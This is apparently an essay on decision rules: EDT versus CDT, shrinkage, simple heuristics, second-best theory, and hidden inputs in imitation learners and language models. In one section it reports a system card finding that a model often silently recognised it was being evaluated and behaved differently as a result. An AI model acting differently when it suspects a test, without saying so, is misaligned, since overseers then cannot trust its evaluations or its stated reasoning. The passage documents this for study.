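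So the remedy requires a reasonable prior and a good idea of how large the errors are. Ben-Haim asks where an agent would get these distributions. An agent that has estimated many similar options can get the prior from those estimates, since their variance is roughly τ² + σ² and it may know σ from the sample sizes. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a method of this kind reduced bias more than existing ones in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A company that runs many experiments is well placed to do this, but someone facing an unprecedented decision has to get the prior another way.

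### Bias and variance

A simple rule avoids some errors by not estimating certain things at all. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain its advantage with a standard result from statistics:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and what a method would estimate on average over many samples. Variance measures how much its estimates differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. In one simulation, temperatures over a year follow a cubic curve, and each method learns from 30 noisy observations. A quadratic curve can't match the true pattern, but it predicts new temperatures better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which can match the pattern but also bends to fit the noise.

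The same thing can happen in the clinic. Suppose the doctor can now test for severity and has a small randomised trial for each group of patients. As before, the true benefit is 20 percentage points for severe patients and 10 for mild ones. She can estimate the two benefits separately, or average the two estimates and use the result for both groups. The average is biased, because it tends towards 15 points, but it uses data from twice as many patients. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in her estimate for mild patients, in percentage points. The last column gives the error for the best weighted mixture of the two methods.

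| Patients treated and untreated, in each group | Separate estimates | One average for all | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| 30 and 30 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| 100 and 100 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

With ten patients in each arm, she would conclude that treatment harms mild patients about 26% of the time if she used separate estimates, and about 13% of the time if she used the average. But if the drug really lowered mild patients' recovery rate by 10 points, the average would tend towards a 5-point benefit, and she would keep treating them however much data she collected.

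The choice between EDT and CDT can involve a similar trade-off. When the doctor can't observe severity, she has plentiful but biased records for EDT, but may have only a small trial for CDT. With ten patients in each arm, the trial's estimate of the overall 15-point benefit has a standard error of about 21 points. Relying on it, she would wrongly withhold treatment about a quarter of the time, losing between three and four recoveries per hundred patients on average. In the original clinic, this is still much better than EDT, which loses 15.

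Suppose instead that the cue is weaker, and the doctor has treated 60% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. Her records then show recovery rates of 66% with treatment and 60% without. The apparent benefit of 6 points is smaller than the true benefit but has the right sign, so an EDT doctor with plenty of records treats everyone and loses nothing. EDT does better than CDT here, despite using the wrong probabilities, because CDT has only poor estimates of the right ones. With a hundred patients in each arm of the trial, a CDT doctor would choose wrongly only about 1% of the time. She could also combine the trial with the records if she had some idea how strong the hidden influence was.

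Gigerenzer and Brighton describe tests of simple rules on 20 real prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. A rule called tallying counts the cues that favour each school, giving them all equal weight. Another, take-the-best, goes through the cues from most to least reliable and decides using the first one that differs between the schools. Multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every cue, fitted the known cases best but predicted new ones less accurately than either rule. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for the others.

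Simple rules don't always do better than more complex ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that orders the cues more carefully, by checking how useful each cue is in the cases that earlier cues leave undecided. This version did worse than take-the-best in an artificial environment with highly redundant cues and better in one with uncorrelated cues. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, so variance accounted for almost all of the difference. Knowing that a simple rule is unbiased therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will do well.

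### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

The best-known test of a simple rule against optimisation comes from finance. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for showing how to choose a portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk, using each asset's average return, variability and correlations with the others. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds, following the 1/N rule, which requires no estimates.

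Two made-up assets show why optimisation is hard. Both earn 8% a year more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns are independent. With ten years of data, the estimate of each average has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so an investor could easily estimate 14% for one and 2% for the other. Markowitz's method would then put seven eighths of the money into the first. The expected return is the same as with equal shares, but the standard deviation of the portfolio rises from 14% to nearly 18%. The investor would need 400 years of data to reduce the standard error to one point.

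DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. The optimisers typically used the previous ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and chose again. None was consistently better than 1/N on any of three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation
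- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the sure return an investor would accept in place of the risky one
- turnover, or how much trading the strategy requires.

According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, 1/N came first out of 15 on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio. Some optimisers therefore beat it on particular measures, though not reliably. DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated that, in the US stock market, the standard optimiser and its extensions would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform 1/N with 25 assets, and around 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

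Gigerenzer later popularised the second figure as a story about investors waiting until the year 2500. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, warns that the research is less clear-cut than the story. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the study concentrated on optimisers with especially large estimation errors and extreme turnover. They proposed strategies that trade less and found that these beat 1/N even with high trading costs. The study's datasets also consisted mainly of portfolios that were already diversified. Dividing money equally is riskier with individual shares, so optimising can help more there. In China's stock market, optimisation remained profitable after trading costs when investors couldn't sell borrowed shares, but the profit almost disappeared when they could.

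Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou reported in 2011 that mixing 1/N with an optimised portfolio improved on the optimised portfolio and beat 1/N in most of their tests. This is shrinkage again, with 1/N in place of the prior mean. But a new strategy can beat 1/N on a few datasets by luck, and researchers may choose datasets that suit it. Li therefore designed a test that combines results from many datasets and applied it to 13 optimising rules that supposedly beat 1/N. The original finding is still strong evidence against plugging ten years of averages into Markowitz's formula, but much weaker evidence against optimisers that restrict or shrink their estimates.

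### The prior inside a simple rule

The success of these mixtures suggests an objection to Gigerenzer and Brighton. A simple rule may work because it contains a good assumption about the world, and an agent that stated the assumption as a prior could do better still. For example, an optimiser would divide money equally if it were certain that all assets had the same expected return, risk and correlations.

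Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved a precise version of this for tallying and take-the-best. For tallying, they started from ridge regression, which chooses a weight for each cue by minimising

(squared prediction error) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

With θ at zero, this is ordinary regression. Raising θ amounts to a stronger prior belief that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the agent knows which way each cue points. Under this assumption, as θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach one. Only these ratios matter when comparing two options, so in the limit the agent simply counts cues, as in tallying.

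They tried the whole range of priors on the 20 problems from the earlier tests. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every problem and for every amount of training data. The best mixture in the clinic table is a small example of this. It lies 38% of the way from the common average to the separate estimate with ten patients in each arm, and 95% of the way with a thousand.

In these simulations, where the agent no longer had to learn which way each cue pointed, ordinary regression also beat tallying, reversing the earlier result. When Parpart and colleagues made the models learn this from the data, simple rules could win again. Part of tallying's advantage may therefore be that it protects an agent from getting a cue backwards.

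This is a good reply to the claim that ignoring information is valuable in itself. It is a weaker argument for replacing an agent's simple rule, because the right strength for the prior differs between problems and an agent with little data may choose it badly. For instance, my mixture of estimates in the clinic is best only for someone who knows how different the two groups are.

The guarantee that more information never hurts also requires a correctly specified model. The objection still gives a designer reason to check whether a simple rule's built-in assumption holds in a new setting before moving the rule there.

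### Whether closer to the ideal is better

Even if the best rule lies between a crude one and the ideal, an agent may not do best by getting as close to the ideal as it can. This follows from the theory of the second best, a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. The theorem covers any problem of maximising a quantity that depends on three or more continuous variables, subject to a constraint. At the optimum, the variables must satisfy several conditions at once. If something prevents one condition from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer best.

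Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, illustrates this with a person whose welfare from *a* apples, *b* bananas and *c* cherries is *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. Under the person's budget constraint, the best bundle has equal amounts of bananas and cherries and gives a welfare of 1.218. Daoust then adds a restriction that makes one of the two conditions for an optimum impossible to meet. A bundle with equal amounts of bananas and cherries still meets the other condition but gives a welfare of only about 1.097, while the best available bundle has 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries and gives 1.108.

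An agent's errors can interact in the same way. The doctor who treated three reports of one fever as independent became over 98% sure of severe illness, when the right figure was 80%. Suppose she also distrusts her colleagues, and so multiplies the odds by 1.6 for each report instead of 4. Her two mistakes nearly cancel, leaving her about 80% sure. If she corrects only the distrust, she goes back to over 98%. The more careful version of take-the-best may be a real example, since it accounts for one kind of dependence between cues and can predict worse as a result.

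*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) shows that the theorem applies well beyond economics, but that some obstacles to reaching an ideal give no reason to depart from it elsewhere. Daoust adds that the variables have to interact, for instance by substituting for each other or cancelling out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state may still be the closest to the ideal if we measure closeness only by things that are good in themselves and always better in greater amounts. For the doctor, that would mean counting recoveries. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell her which features of an ideal decision rule to copy.

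The theorem also does not determine in which direction to depart from the ideal. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the ideal nor the second best is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, because the effect of any one change depends on the context. A designer can often find out whether a change to a decision rule helps by testing the whole agent before and after the change.

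The philosopher Julia Staffel is more encouraging about approximation. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), she argues that people whose probabilities are less incoherent generally have more accurate beliefs and better guidance for action. *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of her book, explains the idea by contrasting a dream job, where coming second brings no benefit, with goods that bring more benefit the closer one gets to them.

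Someone who gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain also 60% would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She would lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If she lowers both probabilities to 55%, her sure loss falls to 10 cents. Her beliefs also become more accurate whether or not it rains, since the sum of their squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505. At 50% each, the sure loss disappears and the sum falls to 0.5.

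How she becomes coherent matters, though. If she keeps her probability of rain at 60% and lowers that of no rain to 40%, she becomes fully coherent, but on a dry day the sum of squared errors rises to 0.72. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* restates Staffel's result that some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to both improve accuracy and reduce the sure loss, though Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small change. The result is compatible with the theory of the second best, which rules out only the assumption that every partial step towards an ideal is an improvement.

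A guarantee about beliefs also covers only part of what a decision rule does. Someone who lowers her probability of rain from 60% to 50% will turn down a bet on rain at 55 cents, which she would have won if it rained, even though her beliefs have become more accurate overall. Beliefs can also be coherent while the rule lacks an input it needs. In the original clinic, the doctor's probabilities are coherent, yet under EDT she still withholds treatment.

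## Testing trained agents and language models for hidden inputs

The doctor gives each option a number and compares them openly, but many machine-learning systems never do this. A designer trains a network to copy recorded choices or to earn a high score, and the resulting decision rule is spread across millions of numerical weights. Such a system can still treat a sign of the right choice as a reason for it. But it is easier to examine than a doctor, because a tester can change one input and rerun the system as often as necessary.

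### Copying a driver's habits

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input includes the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second network's input shows only the road. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake only when the light is on.

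This network can see the pedestrian in front of the car, so it isn't missing an input. It does worse because it has an extra one, the light. The light was a good sign that braking was appropriate while the expert was driving, but once the network drives, the light depends only on what the network has just done.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the network's input included the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played, so a designer relying on the usual held-out check would have chosen the worse player.

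They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, in which one of two otherwise identical networks could see where the car had recently been.

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision figures vary a lot, but all three measures of actual driving favour the network that predicted less well.

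The fix is to experiment on the inputs. With n inputs, the expert might have been responding to any of 2ⁿ sets. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any of these sets by hiding a random selection of inputs during training. They then let it act with different selections and see which inputs go with high rewards. On the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of trial runs. Asking the expert what to do in disputed situations also worked on those tasks, but not in the Atari games. The method needs inputs that each carry one kind of information. When the researchers mixed the inputs together on one control task, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

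Later fixes are narrower. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with networks that repeat their previous action, so it needs no trial runs. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network's attention. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless an expert is available to correct the system as it acts, which is expensive. Newer robot systems have the problem too, and some tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. More data doesn't always help, because copying an input can be an exact solution to the training problem.

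### Taking one's own act as evidence

The sequence models in *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) are closer to the doctor's case, because they do lack an input. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it is just as certain of finding the prize, although its chance is only 50%.

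Like severity in the clinic, the location of the prize influenced the recorded actions, and the model treats its own action as if it had the same cause. Ortega and colleagues call the result a self-delusion.

Their second example shows how the error can grow. One of five arms pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates this expert but isn't told which arm is best. If it counts its own choice as evidence, choosing an arm multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any particular other arm, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies those odds by 3, and a failure divides them by 3.

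| Change in the odds for the chosen arm | Own choice counts as evidence | Only the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays out | × 18 | × 3 |
| The arm pays nothing | × 2 | ÷ 3 |

So the model becomes more confident that an arm is best after choosing it, even when the choice fails. One failure raises that probability from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on a bad arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it chose that arm 19 times and won five times. It ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three runs where it counted only results. Six runs are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the calculation.

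The repair is to treat the model's own past acts as interventions, as CDT does. In this example, this makes the model a Thompson sampler. To train a network to do this, the designer lets it act, asks the expert what they would have done at that point, and trains the network on the answer. Ortega and colleagues left open how to train the network from recordings alone. If the network chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the network's choice may come from a task where the prize is somewhere else.

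They thought the same error could affect language models. People's writing reflects things they know but don't write down, so a model trained on it may treat its own earlier sentence as evidence of what a well-informed writer knew. This argument was about models trained only to predict text. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate answers themselves and training adjusts their weights based on how those answers score, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

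If a system chooses acts by using a trained predictor to forecast what will follow each one, the predictor can be expected to update on everything that tended to go with that act in its training data, including the act's hidden causes, unless the designer prevents this. In that sense, learned prediction is evidential by default. The tickle defence may still apply if the predictor's input includes the agent's reasoning up to the moment of choice. If the agent sometimes acts on impulse against its own conclusion, the designer can condition the prediction on the conclusion instead of the act, as in the earlier example of players who slip.

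### Mistaking luck for skill

Another way to get decisions from a predictor is to give it the desired result as an input. A return-conditioned policy learns from recordings labelled with the total reward that followed. The designer then specifies a high reward, and the policy produces the action that usually came before a reward that high. Decision Transformer, published in 2021, is the best-known system of this kind.

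Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong when results depend partly on chance. In their example, an agent has three options, which are equally common in the recordings. A safe option always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the recordings that ended with a reward of 1, two thirds show the safe option and one third the first gamble. A policy told to earn 1 copies these proportions and gets

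2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More recordings don't help, because the proportions stay the same. The recordings in which the gamble failed carry a different label, so they don't affect the policy's choice.

This mistake differs from the one the doctor makes under EDT. An evidential agent calculates the expected reward given each act, gets −2.5 for the gamble and takes the safe option. The return-conditioned policy instead estimates how likely each act is given the reward, which also depends on how often people in the recordings chose that act.

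Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy can reliably achieve a goal only if assuming the goal will be met doesn't change the probabilities of events outside the agent's control. Asking for a reward of 1 violates this condition, since it amounts to assuming the gamble will pay off. Their fix, ESPER, sorts the recordings into groups so that knowing a recording's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels every recording with its group's average reward. In the example, a group might contain all the recordings of one gamble, each labelled −2.5.

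The experiments compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each act directly. The best possible average score is 1.

| | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile game | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

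The paper also puts Decision Transformer's best Connect Four score at only 0.2, so its 0.80 is doubtful. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to all five million frames did not improve Decision Transformer's results but did improve ESPER's. However, ESPER needs a fairly good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can depend on the training settings.

### Learning from reward in Newcomb's problem

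Unlike these systems, a value-based reinforcement learner learns by trying acts and observing the rewards. It estimates the reward from each act and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the environment responds to the learner's policy as well as to its acts.

Suppose a predictor knows how likely the learner is to take one box, but not which choice it will make each time. If that probability is 90%, the predictor fills the opaque box 90% of the time. The learner then earns $900,000 on average when it takes one box and $901,000 when it takes both. It therefore learns to take both more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. Taking both remains $1,000 better at every stage, so the learner ends up always taking both and earning $1,000, when it would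 have earned $1,000,000 by always taking one box. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that taking one box is clearly the optimal strategy in environments of this kind.

Bell and colleagues prove more generally that a value-based learner can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every act it chooses is among the best available given that the agent follows that policy, which is close to Demski's test of whether an act is acceptable. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some environments a learner normally can't reach one and so never settles.

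Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's auction-based learner takes one box, but it faces a predictor that foresees each individual choice. Whether trial and error produces evidential or causal behaviour therefore depends on both the learner and what the predictor responds to.

### What a robust agent has to know

The doctor's EDT figures depend on her habits, so they fail when those habits change. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough changes of this general kind must have learned what causes what.

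"Robust agents learn causal world models" considers an agent that observes part of its environment, chooses an act and receives a utility. A local intervention changes one environmental variable, for instance by fixing its value, without making it depend on any other variable. Suppose someone could ask the agent for its policy under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. If the agent's answers are always optimal, they determine the causal structure and probabilities of everything in the environment that affects utility. The proof works by gradually changing the mixture and recording where the agent switches from one act to another. If the agent has a small regret, its answers determine an approximate causal model, with an error roughly proportional to the regret. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can find good policies after any such intervention.

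Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients before assessing their risks, so to assess those risks well she has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones that it can't observe.
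- The agent knows which change has occurred. Coping without being told is harder, so the result covers that case too.
- The best policy must depend on the state of the environment.
- The agent's act must not affect utility by changing the environment, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not treatment. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.
- The theorem can fail in a few finely balanced environments.

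Dropping the fourth assumption may not be simple for an agent that looks only one step ahead. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that such an agent can act optimally without learning how likely its acts are to lead to each new state.

The theorem is a strong reason to think that an agent without causal knowledge will eventually fail somewhere. It doesn't show that a robust agent uses CDT, since an EDT agent can also have causal knowledge. It also doesn't show that the agent knows what sways its own choices, because the causal model describes only the agent's environment. For example, the doctor could know exactly how every disease in the ward progresses and still not notice the cue.

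### What language models report about their choices

Asking a language model to explain its choices is a quick way to look for hidden inputs, but evidence from recent models suggests that it can miss some. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model often recognised that it was being evaluated or graded without mentioning it. The company's researchers found this by examining the model's internal activity. When they suppressed the internal signs that it was thinking about a grader, the model communicated differently in coding tasks, so an influence that was sometimes missing from its written reasoning affected its behaviour.

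The model's answers also showed unusual scepticism about its own reports, with repeated advice that researchers check them against evidence about its internal states. That is good advice, but a model could learn to produce it without having any information about what drives its choices.

An influence that is missing from the written reasoning isn't necessarily a hidden input in the sense that matters for EDT. The model may be able to take the grader into account without writing about it, which the doctor can't do with her cue. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to check whether the model's estimates and choices account for the influence, not just read its explanation.

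Another question is whether a model's choices follow from the probabilities it states. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ACCoRD that covers part of this question. It elicits related probabilities or preferences from separate copies of a model and checks whether they are consistent. For instance, "A and B" shouldn't be more likely than A alone. The researchers checked 567 such constraints by hand. Even the best models remain well short of full consistency. But ACCoRD doesn't test choices, so a model could pass every check and still choose acts that its probabilities don't support.

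### Which theory language models favour

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions in 2024. The current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, and 130 attitude questions, which don't. A capability question might be whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with a transparent box should wear a sleep mask, and an attitude question might be whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that an answer can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither, so a model's two agreement rates don't have to add up to 100%.

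The capability questions have become easy. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, whereas random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI. So if a model acts against both theories, misunderstanding them is unlikely to be the reason.

On attitudes, the 2024 study found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. This pattern has continued, with a correlation of about 0.8 across developers between a model's capability score and its preference for EDT's answers over CDT's. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established why. Preferring these answers doesn't show that a model favours EDT in particular, because functional decision theory (FDT) mostly gives the same answers. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place, including in copies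 of the agent and in predictions of what it will do.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in 100 out of 100 samples when asked directly. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey of models in early 2026, found that they took one box in Newcomb's problem but smoked in the smoking lesion. These choices fit both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence. But the models could have learned the most popular answer to each problem, since people have written about both for decades.

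Small changes in wording can also change a model's choice. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but only one when told to ignore what philosophers think. In pilot tests for *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, models cooperated with a copy of themselves less often than they took one box, although the two problems have much the same structure. A model that consistently applied a general rule would treat them alike.

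The experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, shows that training can change what a model endorses. The researchers trained it on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those above the group's average.

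When eight responses cooperate and eight defect, those that cooperate average −0.07 points and those that defect average 1.07. Defection is ahead by 1.13 points however many cooperate, so training favours it, even though a group would score 1 if all its responses cooperated and 0 if all defected. As in the theorem by Bell and colleagues, training compares acts while holding the current policy fixed.

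After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Other answers depended on how the researchers asked. The table mentions LessWrong, an internet forum where one-boxing is popular.

| | Before training | After training |
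|---|---|---|
| Agrees that cooperating with a copy is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agrees that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Prefers CDT when told that LessWrong users favour one-boxing | 11.8% | 25.4% |

The first two answers after training are hard to reconcile, because LessWrong's usual advice is to cooperate. Kimi seems to have acquired a tendency that some prompts bring out, not a settled view. The training is a good example of a hidden cause, because it made the CDT answers more common, yet in the published excerpts Kimi defends its answers with arguments about rationality or about how much LessWrong users know. Halfway through training, a sample response still described the other player as perfectly correlated with Kimi. If that response is typical, training changed how Kimi used the correlation before it changed whether Kimi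 believed in it.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect easily, and they don't know how strong it would be in the more varied training that companies use. The rising preference for EDT's answers suggests that other influences have outweighed this effect so far.

Varying the correlation and observing what a model does is a better way to learn which rule it follows. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similar they are can lead them to cooperate. This is expected under EDT but not under CDT, though a model might also just be kinder to models like itself. The payoffs in Kimi's dilemma allow a sharper test. If the other player makes the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m − 1 under EDT and defecting is worth 2 − 2m. An evidential agent should switch to cooperation when m passes 75%, while a general fondness for similar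 models gives no reason to switch at that point.

### A test that varies the hidden input

In all these questions, the prompt describes the correlation. But something outside the doctor's calculations influences her, so a test for the same problem has to influence the model without telling it about the influence. A modified version of the clinic example can do this.

The tester first looks for a cue that sways the model, such as a phrase in a patient's notes, by writing pairs of notes that differ only in that phrase and comparing how often the model chooses to treat. For example, it might treat 80% of patients whose notes contain the phrase and 20% of the others. The tester then asks separate copies of the model what influenced them, and keeps the phrase only if they don't mention it and their estimates of severity don't change when the phrase is present.

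Next, the tester decides how often the phrase appears in the notes of severe patients and is absent from those of mild ones. The model makes its usual choices for a large batch of patients, and the tester gives it the resulting recovery rates, without the notes. The tester also gives it the true effects of treatment on severe and mild patients, which it needs to apply CDT. The model then chooses for a new batch.

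| How often the phrase matches severity | Recovery in the records: treated / untreated | Recovery if the model follows EDT | Recovery if it follows CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 70% / 55% | 70% | 70% |
| 67% | 66% / 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 83% | 62% / 65% | 55% | 70% |
| 100% | 58% / 70% | 55% | 70% |

A model that follows EDT should stop treating patients when the match passes about 78%, while a model that follows CDT should treat everyone throughout. Only the link between the phrase and severity differs between the rows, so a change in behaviour at that point would be hard to explain any other way. The tester can calculate the expected recovery rate from each patient's severity and the model's choice, which avoids the noise of simulating who recovers.

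Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. In one condition, the model should be told each patient's severity. Both rules then favour treatment, so a model that still withholds it has misread the figures or is using some other rule. Separate copies of the model should estimate how likely severe illness is if they treat and if they withhold treatment. A model that answers 80% and 20% but treats everyone isn't following EDT, whatever theory it endorses. If it answers 50% for both, its choice doesn't show which rule it follows.

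The tester should also include a case in which the hidden influence is useful, such as the earlier variation in which the drug harms mild patients. Otherwise, the test would favour any model that ignores correlations altogether.

Finally, the tester should repeat the exercise, each time replacing the old records with those from the latest batch. A model that withheld treatment from everyone might, like the doctor, start treating again once the records included the results. Its total loss would then depend on how many patients went untreated before that.

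## Weighing the failures and choosing a rule

Tests like the one for the clinic show a designer how much each rule loses on each problem. If one rule does at least as well as its rivals on every problem, the designer can choose it, but often no rule does. In the two robot problems, for instance, EDT loses 10 on Demski's payoffs and CDT loses 10 on Treutlein's, so the designer has to decide how much each loss should count.

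The usual answer is to weight each loss by how likely the agent is to meet the problem:

expected loss of rule r = Σ P(d) × loss(r, d), summing over problems d

This is the standard of bounded optimality, applied to a short list of rules instead of every program the machine could run. To use it, the designer must be able to assign a probability to each problem and measure all the losses on one scale.

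If q is the probability of Demski's payoffs and 1 − q that of Treutlein's, the expected loss is 10q under EDT and 10(1 − q) under CDT, so EDT is better if q is below 50%. But EDT gains its 10 on Treutlein's payoffs only if smoke-lovers already smoke much more often than other robots. Otherwise, they abstain under either rule. If s is the probability that they already smoke enough, EDT is better only when q is below s/(1 + s), which is one third when s is 50%.

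Nobody knows how often real agents meet either kind of problem, but a designer can look at how the two differ. On Demski's payoffs, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking whether or not the hunter is coming, so it doesn't need evidence about its type. On Treutlein's, smoking is worthwhile only for a robot that the hunter will destroy, so the evidence is valuable. CDT is therefore safe when the same act is best whatever the hidden fact is, as in the original clinic, unless that fact depends on the agent's rule, as in Newcomb's problem. When the best act varies with the hidden fact, as for the football fan, an agent may lose a lot by ignoring what its own act reveals.

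### When the probabilities are missing

A designer may have no good basis for the weights. Daniel Ellsberg described a simple case of this in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100. Many people prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences, because black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely.

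Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the preferences by giving the agent a set C of probability distributions. The agent values each act at its lowest expected utility across the set:

a* = argmax min E_P[u(a)], with the minimum over all P in C

If someone thinks urn B holds between 30 and 70 black balls, each bet on it is worth $30 and each bet on urn A is worth $50. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent chooses this way exactly when its preferences meet certain conditions. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion: if an agent is indifferent between two acts, it must consider a mixture of them at least as good. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The theorem doesn't specify which distributions belong in the set, so the designer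 has to choose them.

Leonard Savage suggested a different criterion, minimax regret. The designer finds the largest regret each act could lead to, then chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest.

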